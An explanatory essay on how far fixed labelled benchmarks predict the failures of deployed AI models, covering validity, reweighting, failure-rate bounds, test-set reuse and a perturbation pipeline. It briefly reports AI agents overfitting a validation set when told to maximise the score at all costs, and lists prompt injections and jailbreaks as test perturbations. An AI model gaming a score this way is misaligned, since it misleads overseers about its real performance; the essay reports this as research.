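# Whether fixed labelled benchmarks represent the failures of deployed AI models

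## What a fixed labelled benchmark is and what it is asked to stand for

A machine learning benchmark is a standard test made up of a set of inputs, a task to carry out on them, and a rule for scoring the results. Developers use benchmarks to compare AI models, to decide whether a new version is fit for release, and to find out what it still gets wrong. Nobody can test a model on every input it will receive, so a benchmark serves as a proxy for performance in the real world. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a benchmark can predict that performance only if it captures enough of the setting where people will use the model.

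A fixed labelled benchmark is a set of inputs and correct answers that its makers choose before testing any model and keep the same for every test. The makers often create the difficult cases themselves, for instance by adding typing errors or false assumptions to clean questions. This lets them be sure of the correct answers, but the cases may or may not reproduce the failures that real users run into.

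### A support chatbot and its test set

Suppose a shop that sells home internet routers wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions. (The shop and its numbers are imaginary.) Its engineers write 1,000 clean questions, each with a correct answer. They leave 700 unchanged and run the other 300 through a program. The program swaps letters in 100 questions to make typing errors. It deletes a detail needed for the answer, such as the router's model number, from another 100. It adds a false premise, such as a ten-year warranty that the shop has never offered, to the last 100. A program like this is called a perturbation pipeline. It turns clean examples into faulty ones by applying listed changes at set rates, and it records which change it made.

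Thanks to that record, the engineers have a label for every question before any chatbot runs. The label is known by construction, which means it comes from how they produced the case rather than from someone's later judgement. A typing error leaves the right answer unchanged, but a missing model number changes it, because the chatbot should then ask which router the customer owns. *ToolRobustBench* (2026), a test for AI agents that call software tools, works in much the same way. Its pipeline fills request templates with concrete values to make clean tasks, derives light, medium and heavy variants from them, and attaches the right answer and a diagnosis to each variant. Some variants keep the clean task's answer and others get a new one.

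The real test most like the shop's is probably the one in *RAFT* (2026), which describes a troubleshooting system that looks up past cases. The system's developers swapped adjacent letters in 2% of the longer words, or removed 40% of the updates that followed a user's first report, or inserted one turn from an unrelated problem. The system's score changed by less than one percentage point with the typing errors or the missing updates. *RAFT* warns against treating this result as evidence about behaviour at production scale.

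Production is the setting in which a model serves real users or performs real tasks. For the shop, it is the website, where customers type whatever they like. No program has altered their questions, so there is no record of what is odd about them or what the right reply would be. To learn how often the chatbot fails there, a person or a second AI model has to read conversations afterwards and decide whether it failed, which produces a judged label. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes human graders as the gold standard but slow and expensive, and model graders as flexible and scalable but in need of calibration against people. The two sorts of label can overlap. A free-text reply to a test question still has to be compared with the known answer somehow, and the guide's example of a refund task combines a check that the refund went through with a model's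 opinion on whether the agent showed empathy.

Suppose the shop now tests two models, its current one and a newer candidate, and knows the mix of questions customers send. In practice, it could learn that mix only from many judged labels.

| Kind of question | Number in the benchmark | Present model wrong | Newer model wrong | Share of customers' questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 700 | 14 | 21 | 95% |
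| Typing errors | 100 | 10 | 4 | 3% |
| Missing detail | 100 | 30 | 15 | 1% |
| False premise | 100 | 46 | 20 | 1% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 60 (6%) | 100% |

A failure distribution is the share of all failures in a setting that each kind of failure makes up. On the benchmark, false premises account for 46% of the present model's failures and clean questions for 14%. If the model fails on each kind of question as often in production as it does on the benchmark, clean questions account for about 64% of production failures and false premises for about 16%, because nearly everyone asks clean questions. An engineer would start work on a different problem depending on which distribution they looked at, even though the model has the same weaknesses in both settings.

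### The jobs a benchmark does in development

Teams develop models in a loop. They find failures, change the training data or method, test again and release the result, often in steps to a growing share of users. Then new failures come in. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) automates this loop for small language models and tests the system on AdaptFT-Bench, a benchmark of synthetic logs. The system sorts failures flagged by a person or a grading model into types, builds training examples to correct them and retrains the model. It then checks the new model on the old failures and on a regression set of cases that the old model handled correctly.

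Developers use the benchmark in this loop to rank candidate models, gate releases and diagnose failures. The shop's newer model ranks above its present one because it gets 94% right rather than 90%. To gate releases, developers reject any version that scores below a set threshold or breaks too much that used to work. Atreja and colleagues allow at most two newly wrong answers on the regression set, and Anthropic recommends that regression tests have a pass rate of nearly 100%, so that any drop signals that something is broken. Because the pipeline recorded its alterations, the shop can also see that its present model fails on nearly half the items with false premises, and it can write training examples to address this.

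Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, observes that benchmark scores for AI agents are now used to justify deployment decisions, safety certifications and claims of regulatory compliance.

### What a score may be evidence for

People use a benchmark score to support at least four different claims about production:

- which of two models is better;
- whether a given failure will become more or less common after a change;
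- how often the failure will occur;
- which kinds of failure exist.

Ranking models with a benchmark assumes only that it shows which model is better. Requiring a model to meet a threshold score usually assumes some relation between the failure rate on the test and the rate in deployment. Using the benchmark for diagnosis assumes that the kinds of failure in the test are the kinds worth fixing.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for another. In the shop's example, the newer model does better on the benchmark, getting 6% wrong against the present model's 10%. But when the same results are weighted by the customers' mix of questions, the present model fails on about 3.0% and the newer one on about 3.3%, because the newer model is slightly worse on clean questions, which are most of what customers ask. The claim that false-premise failures will become rarer is still correct, since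 they drop by more than half. Neither benchmark percentage is close to the production rate. The table also has no row for customers who change language halfway through or ask about a returns policy that the shop rewrote yesterday.

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) reviews work on ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark that drove much of the progress of the 2010s. Models that did better on ImageNet also did better on many other datasets. Researchers got the same ranking when they trained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on ImageNot, a deliberately dissimilar dataset they had built from noisy web data. The accuracies did not carry over, even between similar datasets, so ImageNet results were a good guide to which model was better but a poor guide to how often a model would be wrong on other data. Hardt cautions that the stability of rankings does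 not extend to the benchmarks now common for language models, which combine many tasks into one ranking. Adding a few weak models to such a benchmark can reorder the ones at the top.

In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) report on a more recent case, a 149-team competition between AI agents for industrial maintenance. They compared the teams' rankings on the public leaderboard and on a hidden test using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For planning tasks (20 teams) the correlation was 0.69, so the order held up fairly well, though average scores were 11.3 points lower on the hidden test. For execution tasks (13 teams) it was −0.13, but with so few teams the plausible range runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, and Patel and colleagues treat the result as suggestive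 only. The hidden test was also a benchmark, so neither correlation measures a deployed system.

*DataTrace* (2026), a test of agents that trace errors in data pipelines to their source, gives the sharpest example of models keeping their ranking when the kinds of failure differ. It compares faults that the developers injected with incidents mined from real pipelines. It measures the difference by total-variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps between the two shares for each kind of fault. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no kind in common. (The shop's two failure distributions are about 0.5 apart.) For families of fault in *DataTrace*, the distance was 1.0. Real incidents were almost all mistakes of logic that raised no error message, whereas the injected faults were structural. Yet the models ranked in the same order on both, which shows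 that a ranking can stay the same even when the kinds of failure have nothing in common. This evidence is limited, because the comparison used three models and ten real incidents, and three models would fall into a given order by chance one time in six.

Developers can also show that the kinds of failure in a benchmark really occur without establishing their rates. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) uses 22 types of perturbation to test tool-using agents. Its developers tied each type to a published study or to a bug report from a major software framework, and re-read every report by hand. This is good evidence that such failures happen, but a bug report doesn't show how often.

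### Validity in plain words

Researchers who design psychological and educational tests have long worked on the same problem, which they call validity. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies their vocabulary to AI. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure, such as reasoning or helpfulness, which nobody can observe directly. It has content validity if it covers all the relevant cases. It has predictive validity if its scores predict a later outcome that matters, which for a deployed model means its failures in production.

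Above all, they argue that a test can be valid only for a particular claim. Solving Olympiad mathematics problems is reasonable evidence that a model can solve textbook linear algebra, but rather weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert. The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the more support it needs. The shop's benchmark might be valid for the claim that the newer model handles false premises better, but invalid for the claim that 6% of customers will get a wrong answer.

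One kind of validity does not guarantee another. Content validity fails most visibly where a whole topic is missing. Caban cites an analysis that mapped 194,955 benchmark questions onto the risks named in the EU's AI Act and found none about evading human oversight. Predictive validity depends on which outcome one wants to predict. Patel and colleagues define it as agreement between rankings, which is useful for choosing between models but does not measure failure rates. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) shows that two reasonable tests of validity can disagree on the same data. In results for 421 model configurations, the benchmarks of economic work did not form a separate factor, which counts against a separate economic skill, but the same results still held predictive information that a single overall index missed.

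### What reviews of existing benchmarks found

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how carefully benchmark makers handle all this. They narrowed 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences to 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark, then had 29 experts code them using a common list of questions.

Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, though 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 40.7% used constructed tasks, such as questions about fictional conversations. To enlarge their test sets, 47.5% generated synthetic examples, and 27.0% used convenience sampling, which means taking whatever data is at hand. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger of convenience sampling with an exam that bans calculators. Its questions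 use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict its performance on larger numbers, where language models struggle. Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. About half (53.4%) offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting.

That last figure is the most relevant to production, and it is low. But the review leaves out tests that companies build and keep private, it includes no papers after 2024, and agreement between two reviewers coding the same paper was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

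Bean and colleagues studied what benchmark makers wrote, whereas Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, studied the scores. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, and checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models in the same order. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, leaving 48.

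Scores on tests of the same safety concept often correlated weakly, and for refusal of harmful requests, detection of unsafe content and social bias, the correlations were frequently near zero or negative. Among capability tests, however, reasoning tests correlated with knowledge tests about as well as with one another, so the two labels may not refer to different abilities. BBQ, a well-known bias test, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests when scored for accuracy, because its items also require reasoning. In a typical item, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may miss it through prejudice or just through poor reasoning.

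The scoring method also mattered. Two benchmarks with the same answer format agreed more than two that tested the same concept (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When Desai and colleagues divided formats only by whether a judge model scores the test, the format effect rose to 0.526 and the effect of a shared concept disappeared. Switching from built-in answers to a judge model may therefore change a ranking for reasons that have little to do with the models' behaviour.

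Desai and colleagues don't conclude that safety tests are badly made. A concept like bias may have several dimensions that don't necessarily vary together, and a single general ability may explain much of the agreement among capability tests. Desai and colleagues also compare benchmarks only with each other, so two benchmarks could agree perfectly even if neither measures what users encounter.

### Why developers build the labels in

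Despite these doubts, the reasons for the practice are mostly good, and one is cost. *CORRECT* (2025), which injects errors into the records of AI agents working in teams, describes the method as fully automated and scalable to millions of examples. Four expert labellers spent over 120 hours trying to tell its injected errors from real ones and did little better than chance. But they looked at one record at a time, so their result is evidence that each error looks genuine and much weaker evidence that the mix of errors is realistic.

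Fixed benchmarks are also repeatable. *SentinelBench* (2026) tests agents that watch for events over long periods, and is designed so that an email arrives at minute 12 or a share price crosses a threshold at minute 40 every time, for every model. Live websites don't provide this consistency. Developers can also run a fixed test after every change to the software without affecting customers.

Some research also requires the cause of each error to be known. *TRACE* (2026), for example, traces an agent's errors back to the exact piece of context that introduced each one. The paper notes that production logs don't identify that piece and that manual labelling is subjective and prohibitively expensive. *Extending GouDa* (Restat, Conrad and colleagues, 2026) adds that research on data cleaning needs an error-free copy of the data to check repairs against, which its generator supplies along with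 the errors.

Privacy often keeps real data out of public benchmarks. Confidentiality kept the *TRACE* developers from publishing real interactions. According to *Cleaning Maintenance Logs with LLM Agents for Improved Predictive Maintenance* (2025), car manufacturers and workshops rarely release production data, partly for privacy and partly because it would reveal how reliable their equipment is.

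Finally, some failures are too rare to collect. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes an effort to build automatic detectors for broken tests. The developers found few clear violations in their natural transcripts, so they made some and used them only for development, not in the final evaluation, which seems sensible. Constructed cases can also expose faults that real data has missed. *SenWorld* (2026) describes a simulation that generated 717 test cases for a smartphone assistant already in production. The assistant had passed its existing benchmark of real users' requests but failed eight of the new cases, five about call history and three about text messages. Each case referred to a record known to exist in the simulated phone, so the developers could trace all eight failures to the assistant without using a judge model. Eight in 717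 is about 1.1%, but the simulation determined how often such cases came up, so this figure doesn't estimate how often the phone's owners encounter these defects.

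## What theory says a benchmark score can reveal about failures in use

Every benchmark score is an average over the mix of cases its makers chose. Writing that average as a sum shows how it can differ from the failure rate in production.

### The error rate as a sum

Sort all inputs into kinds, such as clean questions and questions with typing errors. Let $b_k$ stand for the share of the benchmark that belongs to kind $k$, and $e_k$ for the fraction of those items that the model gets wrong. The benchmark error rate is each share times the error on that kind, added up:

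$$R_{\text{bench}} = \sum_k b_k\, e_k$$

Production has its own shares, $d_k$, and the model may err at a different rate, $e'_k$, on production inputs of the same kind. Subtracting one error rate from the other gives

$$R_{\text{prod}} - R_{\text{bench}} = \underbrace{\sum_{\text{shared } k} (d_k - b_k)\, e_k}_{\text{different mix}} + \underbrace{\sum_{\text{shared } k} d_k\,(e'_k - e_k)}_{\text{different error within a kind}} + \underbrace{\sum_{\text{missing } k} d_k\, e'_k}_{\text{kinds the benchmark lacks}}$$

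The router shop's current chatbot gets 10% of the benchmark wrong. Suppose customers' clean questions are longer than the engineers' own, so the chatbot gets 4% of them wrong instead of 2%, and that 2% of customers switch language halfway through, which never happens in the benchmark. The chatbot fails half of these customers, and clean questions make up 93% of the total. The different mix of questions in production lowers the error rate by 7.1 points, the harder clean questions raise it by 1.9 and the language switchers add 1.0, so the production error rate is 5.8%. With slightly different numbers, the three effects could cancel out. Matching error rates are therefore weak evidence that the benchmark resembles production.

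For tests of AI agents, Caban instead proposes multiplying the shares of valid signal that survive each stage of the evaluation. If generating tasks loses 30% of the signal, simulating users loses 20% and judging loses 25%, at most 42% remains. Caban offers this as a heuristic, not a theorem. The calculation doesn't apply to error rates, because one distortion can offset another.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, use a similar split to decide how to repair a model. In one example, a model trained on West Virginia census data to predict whether a person has a job was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. If Maryland has more people from groups that were already hard to predict, developers can reweight the old training data. If people with the same characteristics have different chances of a job in the two states, developers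 need new data or new variables. If Maryland has groups that are almost absent from West Virginia, developers should survey those groups. Cai and colleagues compare errors on the same kind of person only when that kind is common in both states, because otherwise at least one state has too few such people for a comparison.

The split depends on the weights used. The formula weights the shop's harder clean questions by their 93% share in production. Weighting them by their 70% share of the benchmark would attribute 1.4 points to them and shift the remaining 0.5 to the different mix. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) warns that any such breakdown depends on the order of the steps, and recommends it only as a rough ranking of which assumptions to test. Considering only one source of change is riskier. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under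 Distribution Shift* (2026), several can occur together in production, and an estimate that represents only one can be wrong.

### How two models can change places

The shop's newer chatbot did slightly worse than its present one on the mix of questions customers ask. The reversal can be much larger, for example when two document-reading models are compared on a benchmark of mostly typed pages and printed scans, but the buyer is a hospital archive full of handwritten notes.

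| Kind of page | Share of benchmark | Share in production | Model A's error | Model B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 50% | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Printed scan | 40% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Handwritten | 10% | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| **Error on the benchmark** | | | **10.5%** | **17.5%** |
| **Error in production** | | | **33.5%** | **19.5%** |

Model A scores 7 points higher than model B on the benchmark but 14 points lower in production, although each model's score on each kind of page is the same in both settings. A is better overall as long as handwriting makes up less than a third of the pages. The archive could have seen this from the errors on each kind of page, but not from the overall scores. If A had been better on all three kinds, no mix of them could have put B ahead.

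Real benchmarks show milder versions of this. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), different ways of sampling the questions changed a model's accuracy by an average of 3.39 points in English and 4.95 in Korean. Some pairs of models could swap places even when the overall ranking stayed much the same. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) describes rebuilding five benchmarks from questions on which no family of models had an unusual advantage. Overall rankings stayed stable, but on four of the five, nearly tied models changed places more often than they did in comparable random subsets. So a moderate change in the mix of questions usually preserves a large lead but often eliminates one of a point or less.

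The total-variation distance between two sets of shares is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. For the documents, it is (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.7. If a model's error rate on each kind of document stays the same from one setting to the other, its overall error rate can change by at most 0.7, or 70 percentage points. This limit is loose here, since it would allow model A's error rate to rise from 10.5% to 80.5%.

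Multiplying the distance by the spread between a model's highest and lowest error rates across kinds gives a tighter limit on how far its overall error rate can move. Model A's error rates run from 5% to 40%, so its overall rate can move by at most 0.7 × 35 = 24.5 points, and it actually moves by 23. Model B's error rates span only 5 points, so its overall rate can move by at most 3.5. The same rule limits changes in the gap between the models. Depending on the kind, A's error rate is between 10 points lower and 20 points higher than B's, a spread of 30 points, so the gap can shift by at most 0.7 × 30 = 21 points, and it shifts by the full 21.

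This is probably one reason rankings often carry over better than error rates. If two models do badly on the same kinds of cases, their error rates may vary widely from kind to kind while the gap between the two models hardly varies. But the mathematics doesn't guarantee this. At the maximum distance, as in *DataTrace*, the bound allows any result, so the rankings matched there because of the particular models compared.

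### What reweighting can and cannot repair

Developers who know the production shares can correct a benchmark score when the benchmark's mix differs from production. They measure the error rate on each kind of item and average those rates using production shares instead of benchmark shares. This is equivalent to weighting each item by its kind's production share divided by that kind's benchmark share. In the example, a typed page gets a weight of 0.2, a scan 0.25 and a handwritten page 8. The corrected error rates, 33.5% and 19.5%, equal the true ones.

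To learn each kind's share of production inputs, somebody has to sort a sample of those inputs by kind. They don't have to judge the model's answers, so this may take much less work than measuring the failure rate directly.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. Suppose 100 of the benchmark's 1,000 pages are handwritten. Model A's uncorrected error rate then has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Reweighting raises this to about 3.9 points, because the 100 handwritten pages now have 80% of the weight. A new test of 1,000 pages in the production mix would have a standard error of about 1.4 points.

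Reweighting also assumes that, within each kind of input, the benchmark's examples are as hard as those in production. If all the handwriting in the test is neat, giving it eight times the weight won't show how well the model reads messy handwriting.

A kind of input missing from the benchmark cannot be reweighted at all, because its weight would be its production share divided by zero. Without any handwritten pages, the benchmark could show only that model A's production error is between 1.5% and 81.5%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) makes the same point using accuracy. It writes overall accuracy as the accuracy on well-covered inputs times their share, plus the accuracy on poorly covered inputs times theirs. The paper calls this a ceiling on accuracy, but the equation is true of any model and limits accuracy only if one also assumes that the model does badly where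 data are scarce.

### Rare failures and false alarms

The mix of failures and successes matters in the same way when developers test a failure detector, such as a grading model that reads conversations and flags the bad ones. Suppose the detector flags 95% of failures (95% sensitivity) and leaves 95% of successes unflagged (95% specificity).

A test set with known labels often contains about as many failures as successes. Among 10,000 such cases, the detector flags 4,750 of the 5,000 failures and 250 of the 5,000 successes. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are failures, is 95%. If only 1% of production conversations are failures, then among 10,000 of them the same detector flags 95 of the 100 failures and 495 of the 9,900 successes. Its precision falls to 95 / 590, or about 16%, even though the detector hasn't changed. Raising precision to 90% at this failure rate, with the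 same sensitivity, would require a specificity of about 99.9%.

False alarms also make improvements harder to see. In this example the detector flags 5.9% of conversations. If a new model halves the true failure rate, from 1% to 0.5%, the flagged share drops only to about 5.5%. Developers can correct for a detector's known errors, but sensitivity and specificity measured on constructed failures may not hold for natural ones, which could be harder to spot.

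### Estimating the kinds nobody has seen

Developers can't weight a kind of failure they have never seen, but they can estimate how often new kinds will turn up. I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), it came out of his codebreaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park.

The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the size of the sample. Suppose a team draws 500 of a chatbot's failures at random from production, sorts them into kinds and finds 40 kinds with a single example each. The chance that the next failure belongs to a new kind is then about 40 / 500, or 8%. The reasoning is that if each failure were removed from the sample in turn, only those 40 would be of a kind missing from the other 499. If the chatbot fails in 3% of conversations,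 new kinds of failure should appear in about 0.24% of them.

A constructed list of failures cannot provide this number, because its makers, not customers' use, determine how many examples of each kind it contains. The shop's pipeline made 100 examples of each of three kinds, so no kind occurs only once and the formula gives zero. If the engineers had written one example of each of 40 kinds, the formula would have given 100%.

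The estimate has limits even when it is based on real failures. It assumes independent draws, which is wrong if one outage causes a hundred similar complaints. For a sample of 500 items, a standard worst-case guarantee, set out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), allows the unseen share to differ from its expected value by about 9 percentage points. Typical errors are smaller, but the 8% figure is still rough. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) notes that the relative error may not shrink to zero even in very large samples, unless the frequencies of the rare kinds fall off in a regular pattern.

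The answer also depends on how finely people divide the data into categories. In data from wearable sensors, Pal and colleagues counted 14 categories when they sorted by activity, 44 when they added sensor tilt and 78 when they added movement intensity. With still finer categories, those seen fewer than five times made up about 95% of the data. An estimate of 8% therefore means little without the list of categories used to calculate it.

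Developers also tend to stop testing once the results look good, which invalidates an ordinary confidence bound. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, offer a bound that stays valid however often developers look at it. It works like a running bet against the claim that unseen failures are still common. The stake grows after each session without a new kind of failure and shrinks whenever a new kind appears. If the claim were true, the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 times its starting value would be at most one in 20, so a gain that large is good evidence against the claim.

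They tested the method on real sessions with coding agents, in which a grading model had found 538 kinds of failure. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that fewer than 10% of further sessions would contain an unseen kind. A version that used cheap, imperfect labels and checked some of them needed only 896 reliable labels, but it had to run 8,943 sessions. The simulated production stream resampled the same sessions, so the experiment tested the statistics but not a forecast of later use. Like reweighting, the method requires test inputs drawn from production, or from another source whose ratio to production is known and bounded. It also describes only one system at a time, so the count has to start again for a new model, which may fail in new ways.

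### Choosing again and again on one fixed set

So far we have assumed that the model was fixed before the test. During development, people also use the test to choose the model, which introduces another error that statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose the shop tries 20 versions of its chatbot, each of which would get 10% of questions wrong in the long run. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance typically shifts a score by about 0.95 percentage points. If these shifts are independent across versions, the shop will choose a version that appears to get only about 8.2% wrong.

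Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured how much the top score was inflated on 14 benchmarks by repeatedly resampling the tasks and ranking the models again. The top scores were 0.09 to 3.86 points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, they lowered the scores of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. Their method placed 13 of the 173 models in a leading group with no clear winner. Halving the inflation takes four times as many tasks.

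Private benchmarks have the same problem, because it comes from chance, not leaked answers. It also arises when developers use the test questions to search for a better prompt. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that it is then unclear what the reported score represents, unless developers use separate questions for searching and scoring.

If developers look at each score before building the next model, every model depends a little more on the test set, and the scores could become much less accurate. In the worst case, the number of test items needed to keep all the scores accurate grows with the square root of the number of models, whereas for models fixed in advance it grows with the logarithm. Going from 100 models to 10,000 would then require ten times as many items instead of twice as many.

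In practice, researchers have found much less overfitting than this suggests. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, review two large studies from 2019. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, another image benchmark, by following the original procedures. Models were less accurate on the new sets, but improvements on the old sets mostly carried over. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in over 100 competitions on the website Kaggle and found little sign of serious overfitting.

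One explanation is that competing models make similar mistakes, which leaves less room to exploit the quirks of a test set. Another is that successful methods can be described in a few words, so they can't contain much information about particular test items. Bertran and colleagues tested this second explanation by letting AI agents develop models on eight datasets for up to several hundred rounds, with scores from a validation set as feedback. Scores on that set stayed close to scores on a hidden one. In 38 of 41 cases, a fresh agent given only the training data and a description of the method in at most 32 tokens (roughly 25 words) came within 5% of the original result or beat it.

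The agents overfitted readily when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score at all costs. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the hidden one, and in all 38 a fresh agent given a short description failed to reproduce the gain.

Limiting feedback can help protect against overfitting. In another of their experiments, the agents learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best, and they did just as well on the hidden data. The ladder mechanism, which Blum and Hardt introduced in 2015, similarly announces a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies a related idea to agents that rewrite themselves. The agent learns only whether a change has passed, and the method divides its allowance for error among all possible sequences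 of decisions.

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, give a reason for caution in applying the ladder argument to current benchmarks, which is that the argument assumes a single ranking. If users can weight several criteria as they like, many more models can rank first under some weighting, and each new record reveals a little more about the test set. They prove that the number of test items needed in the worst case then grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches the square-root rate.

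They also attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two models. When the leaderboard showed every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all tasks, the final model ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials. When it showed only new overall records, the figure was 49%. These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Still, a benchmark that reports a separate error rate for each kind of alteration gives developers the more detailed kind of feedback. It may also have only 100 items of each kind, whereas the validation sets for most of Bertran and colleagues' datasets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples.

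All these studies compare a test set with fresh data from much the same source. A benchmark could pass that comparison and still have the wrong mix of cases, unrealistic examples or missing kinds of case. Suppose the shop trains its chatbot on claims about invented ten-year warranties until it rejects them all. A fresh batch from the same pipeline would confirm the improvement, because it would contain more of the same claims. The chatbot might still be no better for customers who misremember a conversation with a salesperson.

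### Models that score alike and fail differently

Replacing a model can change which failures occur even if the score stays the same. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data. These models may have learned different rules, but developers can't distinguish them by their scores on such data, so which one they get is partly a matter of chance.

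In one experiment, 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. On ImageNet the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's ImageNet score barely predicted its score on the altered images.

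The effect was smaller on ObjectNet, a set of real photographs of objects in unusual settings, where the standard deviation was only about twice that on comparable ImageNet images. The largest differences thus came from artificially damaged images, but D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in a medical system meant for real use. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease varied more on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test.

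A test passed by one version of a model is limited evidence about the next version, even if the same process produced both. The mix of inputs in production may stay the same when a new model arrives, but the new model's error on each kind of input can differ from the old one's, which changes the distribution of failures.

Changing the random seed also changes individual answers. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) trained the 2019 language model RoBERTa-large five times on each of 13 tasks, again changing only the seed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, accuracy averaged 85.05% with a standard deviation of 0.24 points. On average, two copies were both right on 82.44% of the questions, so about 17% of one copy's mistakes were on questions that the other answered correctly.

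This matters for test sets that developers build from a model's known failures. Replacing one BoolQ copy of RoBERTa with another would appear to fix 17% of those failures. It would also break about 3% of the previously correct answers, or roughly 31 in a regression set of 1,000, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. RoBERTa is tiny by current standards, so the percentages may well differ for newer models. But the old model scores zero by definition on any set that consists only of its own mistakes, so a replacement that makes different mistakes will score higher on that set.

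## A perturbation pipeline examined step by step

AdaptFT-Bench, which Fastino Labs published in April 2026, tests software that repairs a model using its logged mistakes. Atreja and colleagues built it to evaluate Pioneer Agent, their retraining system for small models. Real failure logs are often unavailable, so they made seven synthetic logs from public benchmarks. According to Pioneer's post on the research behind the product, a new benchmark was needed because existing ones miss the typos, cut-off messages, contradictory premises and mislabelled feedback that production systems receive.

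One of the seven logs uses GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. Most of the examples below come from this log because Atreja and colleagues report it in the most detail.

### From a clean question to a logged failure

The pipeline first splits the benchmark's training questions into two pools. One is left unchanged and used to train the first version of the model. The other, the inference pool, stands in for users' requests. For each question in the inference pool, the pipeline goes through a list of 33 perturbations and randomly decides whether to apply each one, at a rate set for that perturbation. The decisions are independent, so one question can end up with a typing error, a chatty opening and a missing last line.

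The model then answers both the original and the altered questions. The program checks each answer against the benchmark's and logs it as a pass or a failure. To imitate real traffic, it varies the response times and adds timeouts or retries at a rate of 1.5%. Failures make up 51% to 68% of the entries in the seven synthetic logs, so an agent has far more failures to work on than it would in the log of a chatbot that is usually right.

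Atreja and colleagues divide the perturbations into two classes. "Fixable" noise leaves the user's intention and the right answer intact. It includes typos, bad grammar, odd capitalization, truncation and partial switches into another language. "Poisonous" noise includes false premises, flipped labels, off-topic questions, prompt injections (instructions planted in the input), jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety rules), gibberish and empty messages. Training on a raw poisonous example would teach the model something wrong, so a good agent should leave it out.

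The pipeline assigns the class by type of perturbation, without anyone looking at the altered question. This works well for typos but less well for truncation, because a maths problem usually ends with its question, and cutting off the end may leave nothing to answer. In their breakdown of the GSM8K log, Atreja and colleagues do call truncation only partly fixable. *ToolRobustBench* checked a similar assumption by hand. It removed evidence from a tool's output, kept the original answer as the right one, and asked an annotator whether that answer could still be recovered. It was at least partly recoverable in all 20 lightly damaged cases, 14 of 20 medium ones and 7 of 20 heavy ones.

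The right answer to a poisonous example is hard to determine. Atreja and colleagues describe a maths problem in which "bought" has become "didn't buy", while the stored answer still assumes the purchase. A model that reasons correctly from the new wording will be marked wrong. In production, a user who writes "didn't buy" presumably means it, and there is no earlier version of the question.

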